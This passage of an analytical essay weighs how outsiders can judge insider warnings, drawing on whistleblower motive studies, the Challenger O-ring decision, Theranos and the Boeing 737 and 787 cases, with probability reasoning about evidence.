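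Complaints that reach the public seem to be a worse sign. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) looked at companies whose employees had accused them of financial wrongdoing, in the press or in complaints to the government. These companies went on to correct their accounts more often, face more shareholder lawsuits, and have weaker profits and share prices than similar companies. This is some evidence that the accusers had noticed something real. An accusation can itself cause a lawsuit or a fall in the share price, so the corrected accounts are the most persuasive evidence. But the accusation may also have prompted the kind of scrutiny that would have found errors at other companies too.

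### The motives of insiders who were right

None of these records sorts reports by motive. Beri and Baker (2026) did look at motives in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews and news reports on each case, and recorded a motive only when the evidence seemed good enough.

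At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. At least 33% also had a grudge, and the evidence of one was unclear for another 30%. Money was part of the motive for 27%, although only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them. Motives were usually mixed. The researchers found only one person who might have acted for money alone, Harry Markopolos. He reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and was not an insider.

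Whistleblowers and their lawyers have strong reasons to portray the whistleblower as principled. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case and by looking at colleagues who had faced the same incentives and kept quiet. The 87% may still be too high. It fits an earlier study they cite, in which 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their top three motives, but those people were describing themselves.

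Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half but helped those of at least 17%. A company's harsh treatment of an insider is therefore no sign that she was wrong. Retaliation may be less common among whistleblowers nobody has heard of, since a dismissal or a threat makes a better news story.

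As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often whistleblowers are right. The same 30 people would be on the list even if 30,000 other whistleblowers had been wrong. Lochridge, one of the 30, would probably not be on any such list if OceanGate had retired the Titan after a few more uneventful dives, however sound his advice about testing the hull.

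For the same reason, an outsider can't tell from the 33% alone how much to discount a report because the whistleblower has a grudge. She would also need to know what share of the whistleblowers who were wrong had one. If it was also a third, a grudge would have no bearing on whether the report was true. If it was two thirds, a grudge would halve the odds, and a legislator who had put the chance that the report was true at 53% would lower it to 36%. The moral motives raise the same problem, since someone who misreads a pressure test may be just as principled as someone who reads it correctly.

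Still, at least ten of these 30 people had a grudge and were right anyway, which is enough to show that bitterness alone is not a reason to dismiss a report. Insiders who were involved in the misconduct can apparently be right too. In 2025 the SEC reduced four awards because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, but their information had still led to successful cases.

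A proper comparison of accuracy by motive would need both true and false reports, with each reporter's motives recorded before the outcome was known. Neither Beri and Baker nor NAVEX has such data. Dyck, Morse and Zingales offer something close on financial motives. Health-care employees can often earn a reward under the False Claims Act, because so much of the industry's revenue comes from the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere, and the economists found no sign that the larger rewards had led to more frivolous suits. However, this compares industries rather than individuals, and it doesn't cover grudges.

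## Challenger and Theranos

Individual cases can show how a warning looked to the people who had to act on it, which statistics about thousands of reports don't. The warnings about the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets and about the blood tests sold by Theranos, a Californian company, are well documented and turned out to be right. To judge the listeners fairly, we should ask how strong the evidence was before anyone knew the outcome.

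### The memo about the seals

Challenger broke apart just over a minute after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two boosters. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the booster programme.

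Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, had warned his employer about the joints six months earlier. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the first ring in one joint had never sealed and that hot gas had eroded the second. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He thought that if the same thing happened in a field joint, whose backup seal was less reliable, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a team to work on the problem. The memo appears in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

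Boisjoly had no obvious grievance when he wrote the July memo. In another memo that month, he had warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor, so he was arguing for Thiokol's interests as well as the astronauts' safety. He wasn't seeking publicity either. According to his account on the Online Ethics Center website, his boss stamped the July memo "company private", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Commission in February 1986.

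Boisjoly also had support from outside his company. Between 1977 and 1979, before any shuttle had flown, engineers at Marshall repeatedly objected to the joint's design. In one memo, they called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol apparently never received these memos, so Boisjoly was probably not just repeating them, although both groups relied partly on the same early tests. Marshall did send a copy of the 1979 memo to George Hardy, who managed the booster project at the time and later took part in the discussion the night before the launch.

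But the same files contained reassurance. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall described the history of erosion to NASA headquarters and concluded that it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on a solution. In December Thiokol wrote to NASA asking it to stop tracking the erosion as an open problem. The letter came from Allan McDonald, who ran the company's booster project and later became one of the best-known critics of the launch. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the case for closing the problem, told the Commission he did it "Because I was asked to do it."

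The July memo did not clearly justify grounding the shuttle. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their article with Boisjoly, say that waiting for a new design would have meant a two-year delay. But the memo easily justified testing the putty that protected the rings. The article says the engineers asked for such tests and nobody approved them.

### The night before the launch

Boisjoly's July warning was about erosion. In January he and his colleagues argued more specifically that cold would make the seals more likely to fail. Cold rubber is slower to spring back into a gap, and the forecast for the night before the launch was as low as 18°F (−8°C). Boisjoly compared sealing a gap with cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

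That evening the engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Thiokol recommended waiting to launch until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, because that was the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

Unlike the legislator in earlier examples, these listeners were Thiokol's own managers and its client. They had technical staff, access to test results and more than two hours to question the engineers. They still couldn't test the claim before the launch, because nobody had flown the boosters in such cold.

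The evidence they heard was mixed. After the 53°F flight in January 1985, engineers had found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints, which showed that hot gas had passed the first ring. In a bench test, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, though the soot was paler and there was less of it. The seals had held in four ground firings at 47°F to 50°F, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, cited two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

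Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might prevent launches until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Mason, then decided to recommend launching.

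### Proof that it was unsafe

Lund later struggled to explain why he had changed his mind. He told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't do it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that they could not have proved that the seals would fail, because some seals had held under similar conditions.

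The engineers only needed to show that the cold added enough risk to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose a day's delay would have been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. By the rule used earlier for inspections, NASA should have waited if waiting would remove more than a 0.1% risk of that loss. Mulloy's point about April was a fair objection to a permanent 53°F rule, but a much weaker reason not to wait for one cold spell to pass.

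Those involved disagree about whether NASA reversed the burden of proof. Robison and colleagues quote Russell, who thought the call was much like an ordinary review of the shuttle's readiness, and Hardy, who said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. If Hardy meant that, evidence of a higher risk should have been enough for him, and he must have thought the engineers hadn't provided it.

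The warning also weakened as it passed up the hierarchy. After a first call that afternoon, Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. When Thiokol returned to the second call with its new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The engineers' managers had just overruled them, so the engineers' silence was poor evidence that they agreed.

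At five the next morning, William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that the matter had been resolved. The launch director and three other senior officials said they had not heard about Thiokol's objections before the launch. Lucas told the Commission he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. An official who hears that "some people" were worried should ask how many people knew enough to have a view, and what each of them thought.

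McDonald, who was at Kennedy that night, kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch. After the accident, he alerted the Commission to the telephone call, according to the Online Ethics Center. He and Boisjoly testified about it on 14 and 25 February 1986.

The witnesses testified after the accident, which could have affected their memories. But the charts, the 1985 memos and Thiokol's fax recommending the launch all dated from before it, and NASA's witnesses agreed that Thiokol had at first advised against launching. The witnesses disagreed mainly about whether NASA had pressured Thiokol. Boisjoly said he had felt strong pressure, Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was like many others. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had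 changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". The documents support that conclusion less directly than they support the change itself, because it concerns the managers' motives.

### The flights without damage

The listeners had access to better evidence than anyone showed them. On the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which heat had damaged the O-rings or gas had passed them. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission later added the flights without any damage:

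| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be only about 1 in 300. The Commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. No one could have seen this pattern from the damaged flights alone, because they don't show how often warm flights came back undamaged.

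In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk to Challenger using only data available the night before the launch. They looked at how often O-rings had eroded in the six field joints on each of 23 earlier flights, and extended the trend down to 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at launch. They estimated at least a 13% chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that to about 2%.

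No flight had been colder than 53°F, so their estimate depends on assuming the trend continued. Draper (1995) tested that assumption by comparing six statistical models. Most fitted the earlier flights almost equally well but gave quite different predictions for 31°F. When Draper combined them, the range of plausible values for the chance of erosion in each joint widened from 50–100% to 33–100%.

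Even the low end of that range was alarming, and Draper found that allowing for the extra uncertainty strengthened the case against launching. Uncertainty was a reason to wait, but Thiokol's managers called the data inconclusive when they recommended the launch.

In one of Draper's six models, temperature had no effect, as some people involved in the decision believed. Draper initially gave each model an equal chance, and the data cut this one's probability from 17% to 0.5%. By the same calculation, a manager who had been 90% sure that temperature didn't matter should have been only about 18% sure after seeing the data.

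### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers for failing to show this pattern. As Robison and colleagues describe his argument, none of the engineers' 13 charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature, and the charts left out 92% of the temperature data. Tufte thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing damage plotted against temperature for all the flights on a single graph.

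Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn that graph because they had calculated the temperature of the rings for only two of the damaged flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every launch, along with other data, and received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because the rings warm slowly. On the coldest earlier flight, the rings were at 53°F when the air was at 64°F. Tufte's own graph mixes the two kinds of temperature, and it plots a score for total damage, whereas the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past the rings.

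Boisjoly co-wrote this reply and was defending his own reputation. But whether he had the data is a factual question, and a pre-accident record of his request would be good evidence on his side. The engineers also had less than an hour to prepare their charts, according to the Online Ethics Center. Tufte seems right that the missing comparison would have been powerful, but NASA could have made it too, since it knew the weather at its own launches.

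The reply also admits that two flights are not strong evidence of a trend. It says the engineers' main argument was that the launch would be far outside their experience. They thought no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, but they had lost that argument in August and felt unable to make it again. So they proposed 53°F as a limit, which looked arbitrary to a manager who knew that gas had passed a ring at 75°F. An insider who has already lost an argument may make a weaker claim than the one he believes, and a listener can find out by asking him what he would do if the decision were his.

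### Why the managers were not alarmed

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why the danger seemed smaller at the time than it does now. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, and engineers would think they had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak, because they came from unusual events that nobody expected to happen again, such as the record cold of January 1985. When erosion became frequent, it started to look normal for the machine. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance.

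In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct, contrary to the popular view that managers knew the danger and ignored it. Senior officials didn't correct the mistake because they depended on the project's own engineers and managers for information.

This convincingly explains how honest people could find the warning weak, but it doesn't show that they judged it well. The Commission noted that neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed the full record of flights. Feynman compared their reasoning to Russian roulette, because they took each flight that survived with damaged seals as a reason to worry less about the next one. Like OceanGate's early dives, those flights were some evidence of safety, but the damage to the seals was also evidence of danger.

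### What the Theranos insiders had seen

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors eventually valued the company at about $9 billion. From 2013 it sold tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies and ran some of them on its own machine, the Edison.

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung both joined Theranos in 2013, soon after university. Shultz helped check the accuracy of the Edison's tests. John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the company had claimed in a document that a test for a sexually transmitted infection detected 95% of cases, although the two experiments behind it had found 65% and 80%. Cheung worked in the laboratory that tested patients' blood. She saw the Edison fail quality checks, and saw colleagues discard results as outliers until it passed.

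Both also objected to how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples sent from outside to show that its results are accurate. The laboratory must treat these samples the same way it treats patients' blood. Theranos reported results from ordinary commercial machines, although it was using the Edison for some patients. In early 2014 Shultz, using a false name, described this to New York State's health department, and then he wrote to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, replied scathingly, and Shultz and Cheung both resigned that April.

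Adam Rosendorff, a doctor, directed the Theranos laboratory until late 2014. He heard from other doctors whose patients had received implausible results, and came to believe the company was putting patients at risk.

None of the three had an obvious reason to invent a story. Shultz had a strong reason to keep quiet, since his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the company's board. Rosendorff's motives were more mixed, because as laboratory director he was legally responsible for the results and so had an interest in showing that he had objected to them.

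### How the company replied and how a reporter checked

Theranos used lawyers and private investigators against its former staff. Two of its lawyers confronted Tyler Shultz at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. A man waiting outside Cheung's new workplace handed her a letter threatening to sue. Lawyers had already pressed Rosendorff to delete work emails he had sent to his private account.

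When Carreyrou published his first article in October 2015, the company blamed "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees and industry incumbents". Shultz and Cheung were inexperienced, but it takes little experience to notice that a machine gives different answers for the same blood, or that 65% and 80% fall short of 95%. Rosendorff was an experienced pathologist. Their anger didn't explain their complaints either, since Shultz had put his in writing while he still worked there.

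Theranos could have answered by running the same blood samples through the Edison and a standard machine and publishing the results. An outsider in 2015 could reasonably have counted its failure to do so against the company.

Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that the tip reached him through people including Richard Fuisz, an inventor who had fought Theranos in court over a patent. He therefore had good reason to be careful, and he looked for people who had worked in the laboratory. Rosendorff told him about the proficiency tests and the doctors' complaints, and Shultz and Cheung separately supported much of his account. The three had overlapped at the company, and Shultz and Cheung were friends who had discussed their worries, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. But Shultz also had emails and test data, which didn't depend on anyone's memory.

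Carreyrou then looked for evidence from outside the company. He interviewed doctors and patients in Arizona, where Theranos sold many of its tests, and had his own blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp, a conventional laboratory. Theranos flagged as abnormal four results that LabCorp found normal. A single comparison couldn't show which laboratory was right, but anyone near a Walgreens that offered Theranos tests could have repeated it.

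### What inspectors and juries decided

In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors visited Theranos's California laboratory that month. In January 2016 the agency said problems there posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", citing a test of how quickly blood clots. Theranos later voided all the Edison results it had given patients in 2014 and 2015, and in July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate.

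These findings largely settled whether the insiders were right about the quality of the testing, but they did not establish what Holmes had known or intended. In January 2022 a jury convicted her on four of the 11 fraud counts against her, according to Local News Matters' *Court unanimously denies Theranos CEO's request for rehearing on fraud conviction* (2025). All four concerned investors. The jury acquitted her on the four counts about patients and could not agree on the other three. A separate jury convicted Balwani that July on all 12 counts against him, including those about patients.

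The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, which didn't require it to accept everything the laboratory staff had said. It acquitted her on the counts of defrauding patients, but that doesn't mean the jury found that the tests worked.

Rosendorff testified against Holmes, and her lawyers attacked his competence. On appeal, she argued that the trial judge had limited their questions about his claim that Theranos had more problems than any other laboratory where he had worked. The appeal court rejected that argument, according to ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal reheard*. After the trial, Rosendorff had turned up at Holmes's home, apparently distressed about his part in her conviction, and she asked for a new trial. He then told the judge under oath that his testimony had been true. Insiders who regret what their report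 did to someone may still believe it was accurate.

The courts upheld Holmes's conviction in 2025. In March 2026 a judge cut her sentence of 11 years and three months by a year, as Law360's *USA v. Holmes et al* reports. She had also asked the Trump administration to commute it, according to Dunn and Deliso's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). Balwani, whose sentence is nearly 13 years, asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review his conviction. He argues that prosecutors failed to correct false testimony from investors. Even if he is right, that would not affect what the laboratory staff had reported.

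### The danger of learning from warnings that proved right

In both cases the listeners could have taken an inexpensive precaution without first deciding whether to trust the insider, and it would have been sensible even if the warning had been wrong. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, and Walgreens could have sent the same patients' blood to two laboratories.

If the statisticians' estimate of a 13% risk was right, Challenger was likely to survive. Managers would then have had a successful flight at 31°F to cite against the next engineer who worried about the cold, and Boisjoly might have become known for raising false alarms, even though his evidence would have been just as good. An outsider who judges past warnings only by their outcomes will be unfair to people who correctly reported a moderate risk, and too generous to people who guessed and were lucky.

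These two cases, like the earlier sample of 30 notable whistleblowers, leave out the insiders who were wrong. An overruled memo or a company's threats are therefore not in themselves signs that a warning is true.

A second warning before Challenger's launch is now mostly forgotten. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly, and McDonald raised the ice as well. Ice did not cause the accident, but that doesn't show the concern was mistaken, just as the accident alone doesn't show how strong the evidence about the seals had been.

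## Boeing and Facebook

The engineers who warned about Challenger and the staff who reported Theranos were right about the things that mattered most. The insiders at Boeing and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) have a more mixed record. Officials have confirmed some of their claims, disputed others and not yet settled the rest. An overall verdict on whether each person was right would therefore be misleading, and it is better to follow each claim separately.

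### Ed Pierson and the 737 factory

In 2018, Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In written testimony to a House committee that December, Pierson (2019) described "a factory in chaos" and said he had warned senior managers about it months before the first crash.

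Most of what Pierson described was checkable. Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. According to The Daily Herald, Pierson said that staff were working seven days a week, that overtime had more than doubled, and that some people were doing jobs for which they had no training. Payroll and training records would show whether he was right. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020, devotes a chapter to production pressure and concludes that senior leaders "chose to put production priorities above safety". Pierson's law firm, Constantine Cannon, quotes this passage with approval. Only the majority party's staff prepared the report, so it carries less weight than a joint one would.

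In 2019, Pierson did not make the separate claim that conditions in the factory caused the crashes. According to FlightGlobal, he was worried about faulty angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing told KIRO 7 that any link between production problems and the crashes was "completely unfounded". In April 2024, Pierson (2024) told the Senate that dangerous manufacturing conditions "led to" both crashes. His claim had grown stronger over time, as had David Lochridge's account of the Titan.

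Investigators agree that in both crashes a sensor gave false readings and flight-control software called MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the first aircraft's sensor, a replacement that had not come from the Renton production line. Ethiopian investigators blamed the second aircraft's false readings on an electrical fault dating from production. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) replied that the evidence did not support this, and thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Each country had something to protect, since Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is American. Pierson's causal claim is therefore weak for the first crash and disputed for the second.

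In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB found that workers at Renton had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, and blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight. Pierson had warned about this kind of mistake at the same factory five years earlier.

### John Barnett's parts and oxygen bottles

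John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years. From 2010 he was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787. He said the factory had lost track of defective parts. In early 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed that at least 53 "non-conforming" parts were missing, according to the blog Air101 (2019). Boeing says it has since fixed its tracking.

Barnett also said that workers under pressure had taken substandard parts from scrap bins and fitted them to aircraft. The FAA's count supports this only indirectly, because a missing part could have been fitted to an aircraft or thrown away. Barnett said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Barnett on Why He Won’t Fly on a Boeing 787 Dreamliner* that many of the lost parts had turned out to be on aircraft, unrepaired. Boeing denied fitting faulty parts. Barnett died in March 2024, partway through giving evidence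 in a lawsuit against the company, so nobody can now ask him which aircraft he meant.

Barnett's best-known claim was about emergency oxygen. After he found bottles that did not discharge, Boeing tested 300 bottles and 25% failed, according to FlightGlobal. In the BBC's *Boeing whistleblower raises doubts over 787 oxygen system*, Barnett concluded that a quarter of the masks on a 787 might not work.

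With a sample of 300, chance alone would put the estimate off by only about 5 percentage points. But Barnett said the bottles came "straight out of stock", as The Independent reported, so the test did not cover bottles already in aircraft. Boeing said it had found some faulty bottles in 2017 and removed them, and that it tests the systems repeatedly before and after fitting them. The FAA told Barnett that Boeing was dealing with the problem.

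Both sides therefore agree that some bottles were faulty but disagree about how many reached passengers. A small test could have settled most of that disagreement. If a quarter of the bottles in service were faulty, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that 20 picked at random would all work.

Few complaints to the FAA get as far as Barnett's did. Flying's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints* describes 728 complaints between 2020 and 2023, about 8.5% of which led to a finding that someone had broken the rules. The agency dismissed nearly 40% before any fact-finding, often because they lacked information or repeated earlier allegations, so an outsider can't infer from the 8.5% how many were true.

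Another 787 insider, Martin Bickeboeller, complained in 2014 about several suppliers. The FAA upheld his complaint about an Italian one and did not examine the others. Company investigators had earlier asked him whether he was inventing problems in Italy so he could visit his mother in Germany, The Daily Herald reports.

### Sam Salehpour's gaps

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage in carbon-fibre sections and then joins them. If the gap between two sections is wider than 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of paper, workers are supposed to fill it with a thin piece called a shim. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer with almost 40 years in the industry, told the FAA in January 2024 that Boeing had left gaps unfilled and forced the sections together. In April he went public, warning that the fuselage could eventually fall apart in flight, as Rose (2024) reported in *FAA investigates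 fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787*.

He gave the Senate internal presentations, data and emails, according to The Chronicle, a newspaper in Washington State. Nobody disputed that there had been gaps. Boeing had found them in 2020, and they were among the reasons deliveries stopped for nearly a year starting in 2021. The argument was about how many gaps workers had left unfilled and whether those gaps were dangerous.

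Salehpour's and Boeing's figures seemed to contradict each other completely. Salehpour said that at two of the main joins on 26 aircraft, workers had failed to shim excessive gaps 98.7% of the time. Steve Chisholm, a chief engineer at Boeing, said the result was "exactly opposite", with close to 99% of measurements meeting the requirement, The Chronicle reported.

But Salehpour's percentage covered only the gaps that were already too wide, while Boeing's covered every hole it had measured. If 100 of 10,000 holes had an excessive gap and workers had shimmed only one, both percentages would be correct.

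Their totals still conflict, though by much less. Salehpour counted nearly 8,000 unfilled gaps. Boeing measured about 2,000 holes at each of five joins, or 260,000 holes on 26 aircraft, and 1% of that is 2,600. If each gap corresponds to one hole, Salehpour found about three times as many as Boeing's figure implies, and anyone with the inspection data could find out why.

Fortune (2024) reported that 98.7% of 29 inspected aircraft had excessive gaps. That can't be right, because 28 of 29 aircraft would be 96.6% and all 29 would be 100%. In Axios' *Boeing whistleblower takes aircraft flaw allegations to Senate investigators* (2024), Salehpour is clearly talking about a share of gaps, not of aircraft.

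Boeing used tests to argue that the gaps were harmless. From 2010 it put a complete 787 through 165,000 simulated flights, about three and a half lifetimes, and found no structural damage, even though that aircraft had gaps too. Engineers also broke a stiffening rod in a fuselage section with a 300-pound weight, then applied loads 15% above normal 40,000 times, and the damage did not grow. This is good evidence against Salehpour's worst forecast. However, Boeing tested only one full airframe, and its gaps may have been smaller than the worst ones in later aircraft. Boeing's description of the result, "zero findings in fatigue in our composite structure", also doesn't cover the parts of a 787 that are not composite.

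The FAA has since found dangerous gaps elsewhere on the aircraft. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2025) orders inspections of the forward pressure bulkhead, a wall near the nose that holds in the cabin's air. The agency issued the rule after reports of excessive gaps and "pull-up", the force that draws parts together. It judged the condition unsafe because cracks could grow unnoticed and weaken the main structure. The rule covers 135 American aircraft. In a similar rule, the FAA (2026) required repeated inspections of plates that help join the wings to the body on 17 aircraft. Boeing, which had investigated that fault itself, told FlightGlobal that it had corrected the cause and that the 787 fleet could keep flying.

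So excessive gaps and force can make a 787 unsafe, as Salehpour said, and this should raise an outsider's confidence in his reasoning. But neither rule mentions him or concerns the fuselage joins he complained about. The FAA also expected the bulkhead inspection to take ten hours and cost $850 per aircraft, which suggests it did not think the aircraft were about to break up.

The FAA investigated Salehpour's own allegations too. According to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*, his lawyer, Debra Katz, wrote in June 2025 that an official had told her six months earlier that the report was finished. She had "understood from his comments" that the agency had substantiated many of the concerns, but he could not give details, and the report was still unpublished. Her impression, as Salehpour's advocate, of what the official hinted is weak evidence, and it doesn't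 show which concerns the FAA upheld. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) again let Boeing issue safety certificates for all new 787s, after eight months of data showing consistent quality. That is reassuring about new aircraft, but nearly 1,000 older ones were already flying with gaps in 2024.

Outsiders should also be careful about how they count apparent support for Salehpour. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) published a letter from an anonymous mechanic who had prepared 787 fuselage sections and had nightmares about the aircraft falling out of the sky. He was in a position to know, but he wrote six days after Salehpour went public, so he may have been reacting to the news. The Foundation for Aviation Safety commented on both FAA rules and complained about Boeing's manufacturing. Its director is Ed Pierson, according to a caption in UPI's *Boeing Employees Testify On Safety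 Culture At The Manufacturer During Senate Hearing* (2024), so an outsider who has already counted him shouldn't count the foundation as a separate source.

### How much one failure says about another

Salehpour testified three months after the door plug blew out, when many people were ready to believe anything bad about Boeing. A missing bolt on a 737 is connected to gaps in a 787 only if Boeing has some wider weakness, such as pressure to rush, that makes both more likely. There is some evidence of such a weakness. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported in September that Boeing employees still felt pressure to put speed before quality.

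An invented example shows how much this should matter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that Boeing has a company-wide weakness in quality control. She thinks a particular dangerous fault in the 787 has a 20% chance of being real if the weakness exists and 5% if it doesn't. She judges the door plug failure four times as likely if the weakness exists, but the MAX crashes only 1.5 times as likely, because they arose mainly from software design rather than careless assembly.

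| What she has learned | Chance of a company-wide weakness | Chance of the 787 fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 9.5% |
| The MAX crashes | 39% | 11% |
| The door plug failure | 63% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 16% |
| The weakness certainly exists | 100% | 20% |

737 failures alone can't raise her probability above 20%, however many there are, because even a badly run company builds most of its parts properly. One report about the 787 itself with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it from 9.5% to 51%. The door plug failure is far stronger evidence for Pierson's claims, because they concerned the same factory.

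The MAX crashes matter more for judging Boeing's replies. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That is a good reason to ask for its raw test results instead of relying on a press briefing. Boeing behaved better in April 2024, when an employee reported that colleagues might have skipped inspections where the 787's wings join the body. The company told the FAA itself, according to Flying's *FAA Launches Investigation Into Boeing 787 Production Line*, and a manager publicly thanked the employee. TribLive pointed out that the problem was unrelated to the gaps Salehpour described, but possible false records on the same model are a reason to double-check Boeing's other 787 inspections.

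### The Air India crash

On 12 June 2025 an Air India 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. It was the model's first fatal crash. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported on Katz's letter about the unpublished FAA investigation. A reader of both stories could easily have concluded that Salehpour had been right.

But Salehpour had warned that fuselages would weaken over years and break apart in the air, whereas this aircraft lost thrust and hit a hostel. India's preliminary report found that both fuel control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" and then back. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he didn't. Pilots must lift each switch before moving it, and guards on both sides protect it from accidental knocks (aero.de, *Indien*, 2026). The head of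 the FAA said in July 2025 that he was very confident the fuel control unit had no mechanical fault.

Indian investigators have not yet announced a cause. On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The court was hearing a petition from the captain's father, who wants a separate independent inquiry.

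Nothing in the official findings so far involves gaps between fuselage sections. The crash was about as likely whether Salehpour was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio for his claim is close to 1. If investigators find a manufacturing fault in the fuel system, the crash would count slightly in his favour, as the door plug does, but it would not count at all if they find that a pilot moved the switches. The Week's *Die another day* (2026) describes how theories about hidden faults in the 787's computers have spread.

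News reports can also link a reassuring finding to the wrong aircraft. In July 2026 a minister told India's parliament that tests on a fuel control switch had found no abnormality. The switch came from a 787 that Air India had grounded in February 2026 after a pilot raised concerns, according to Eastern Eye and News Arena's *No fault found in fuel control switch of grounded AI aircraft* (2026). IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) and aero.de wrongly attributed the switch to the 787 that had crashed. A sound switch on one aircraft is only weak evidence about the switches on another.

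### Frances Haugen's documents

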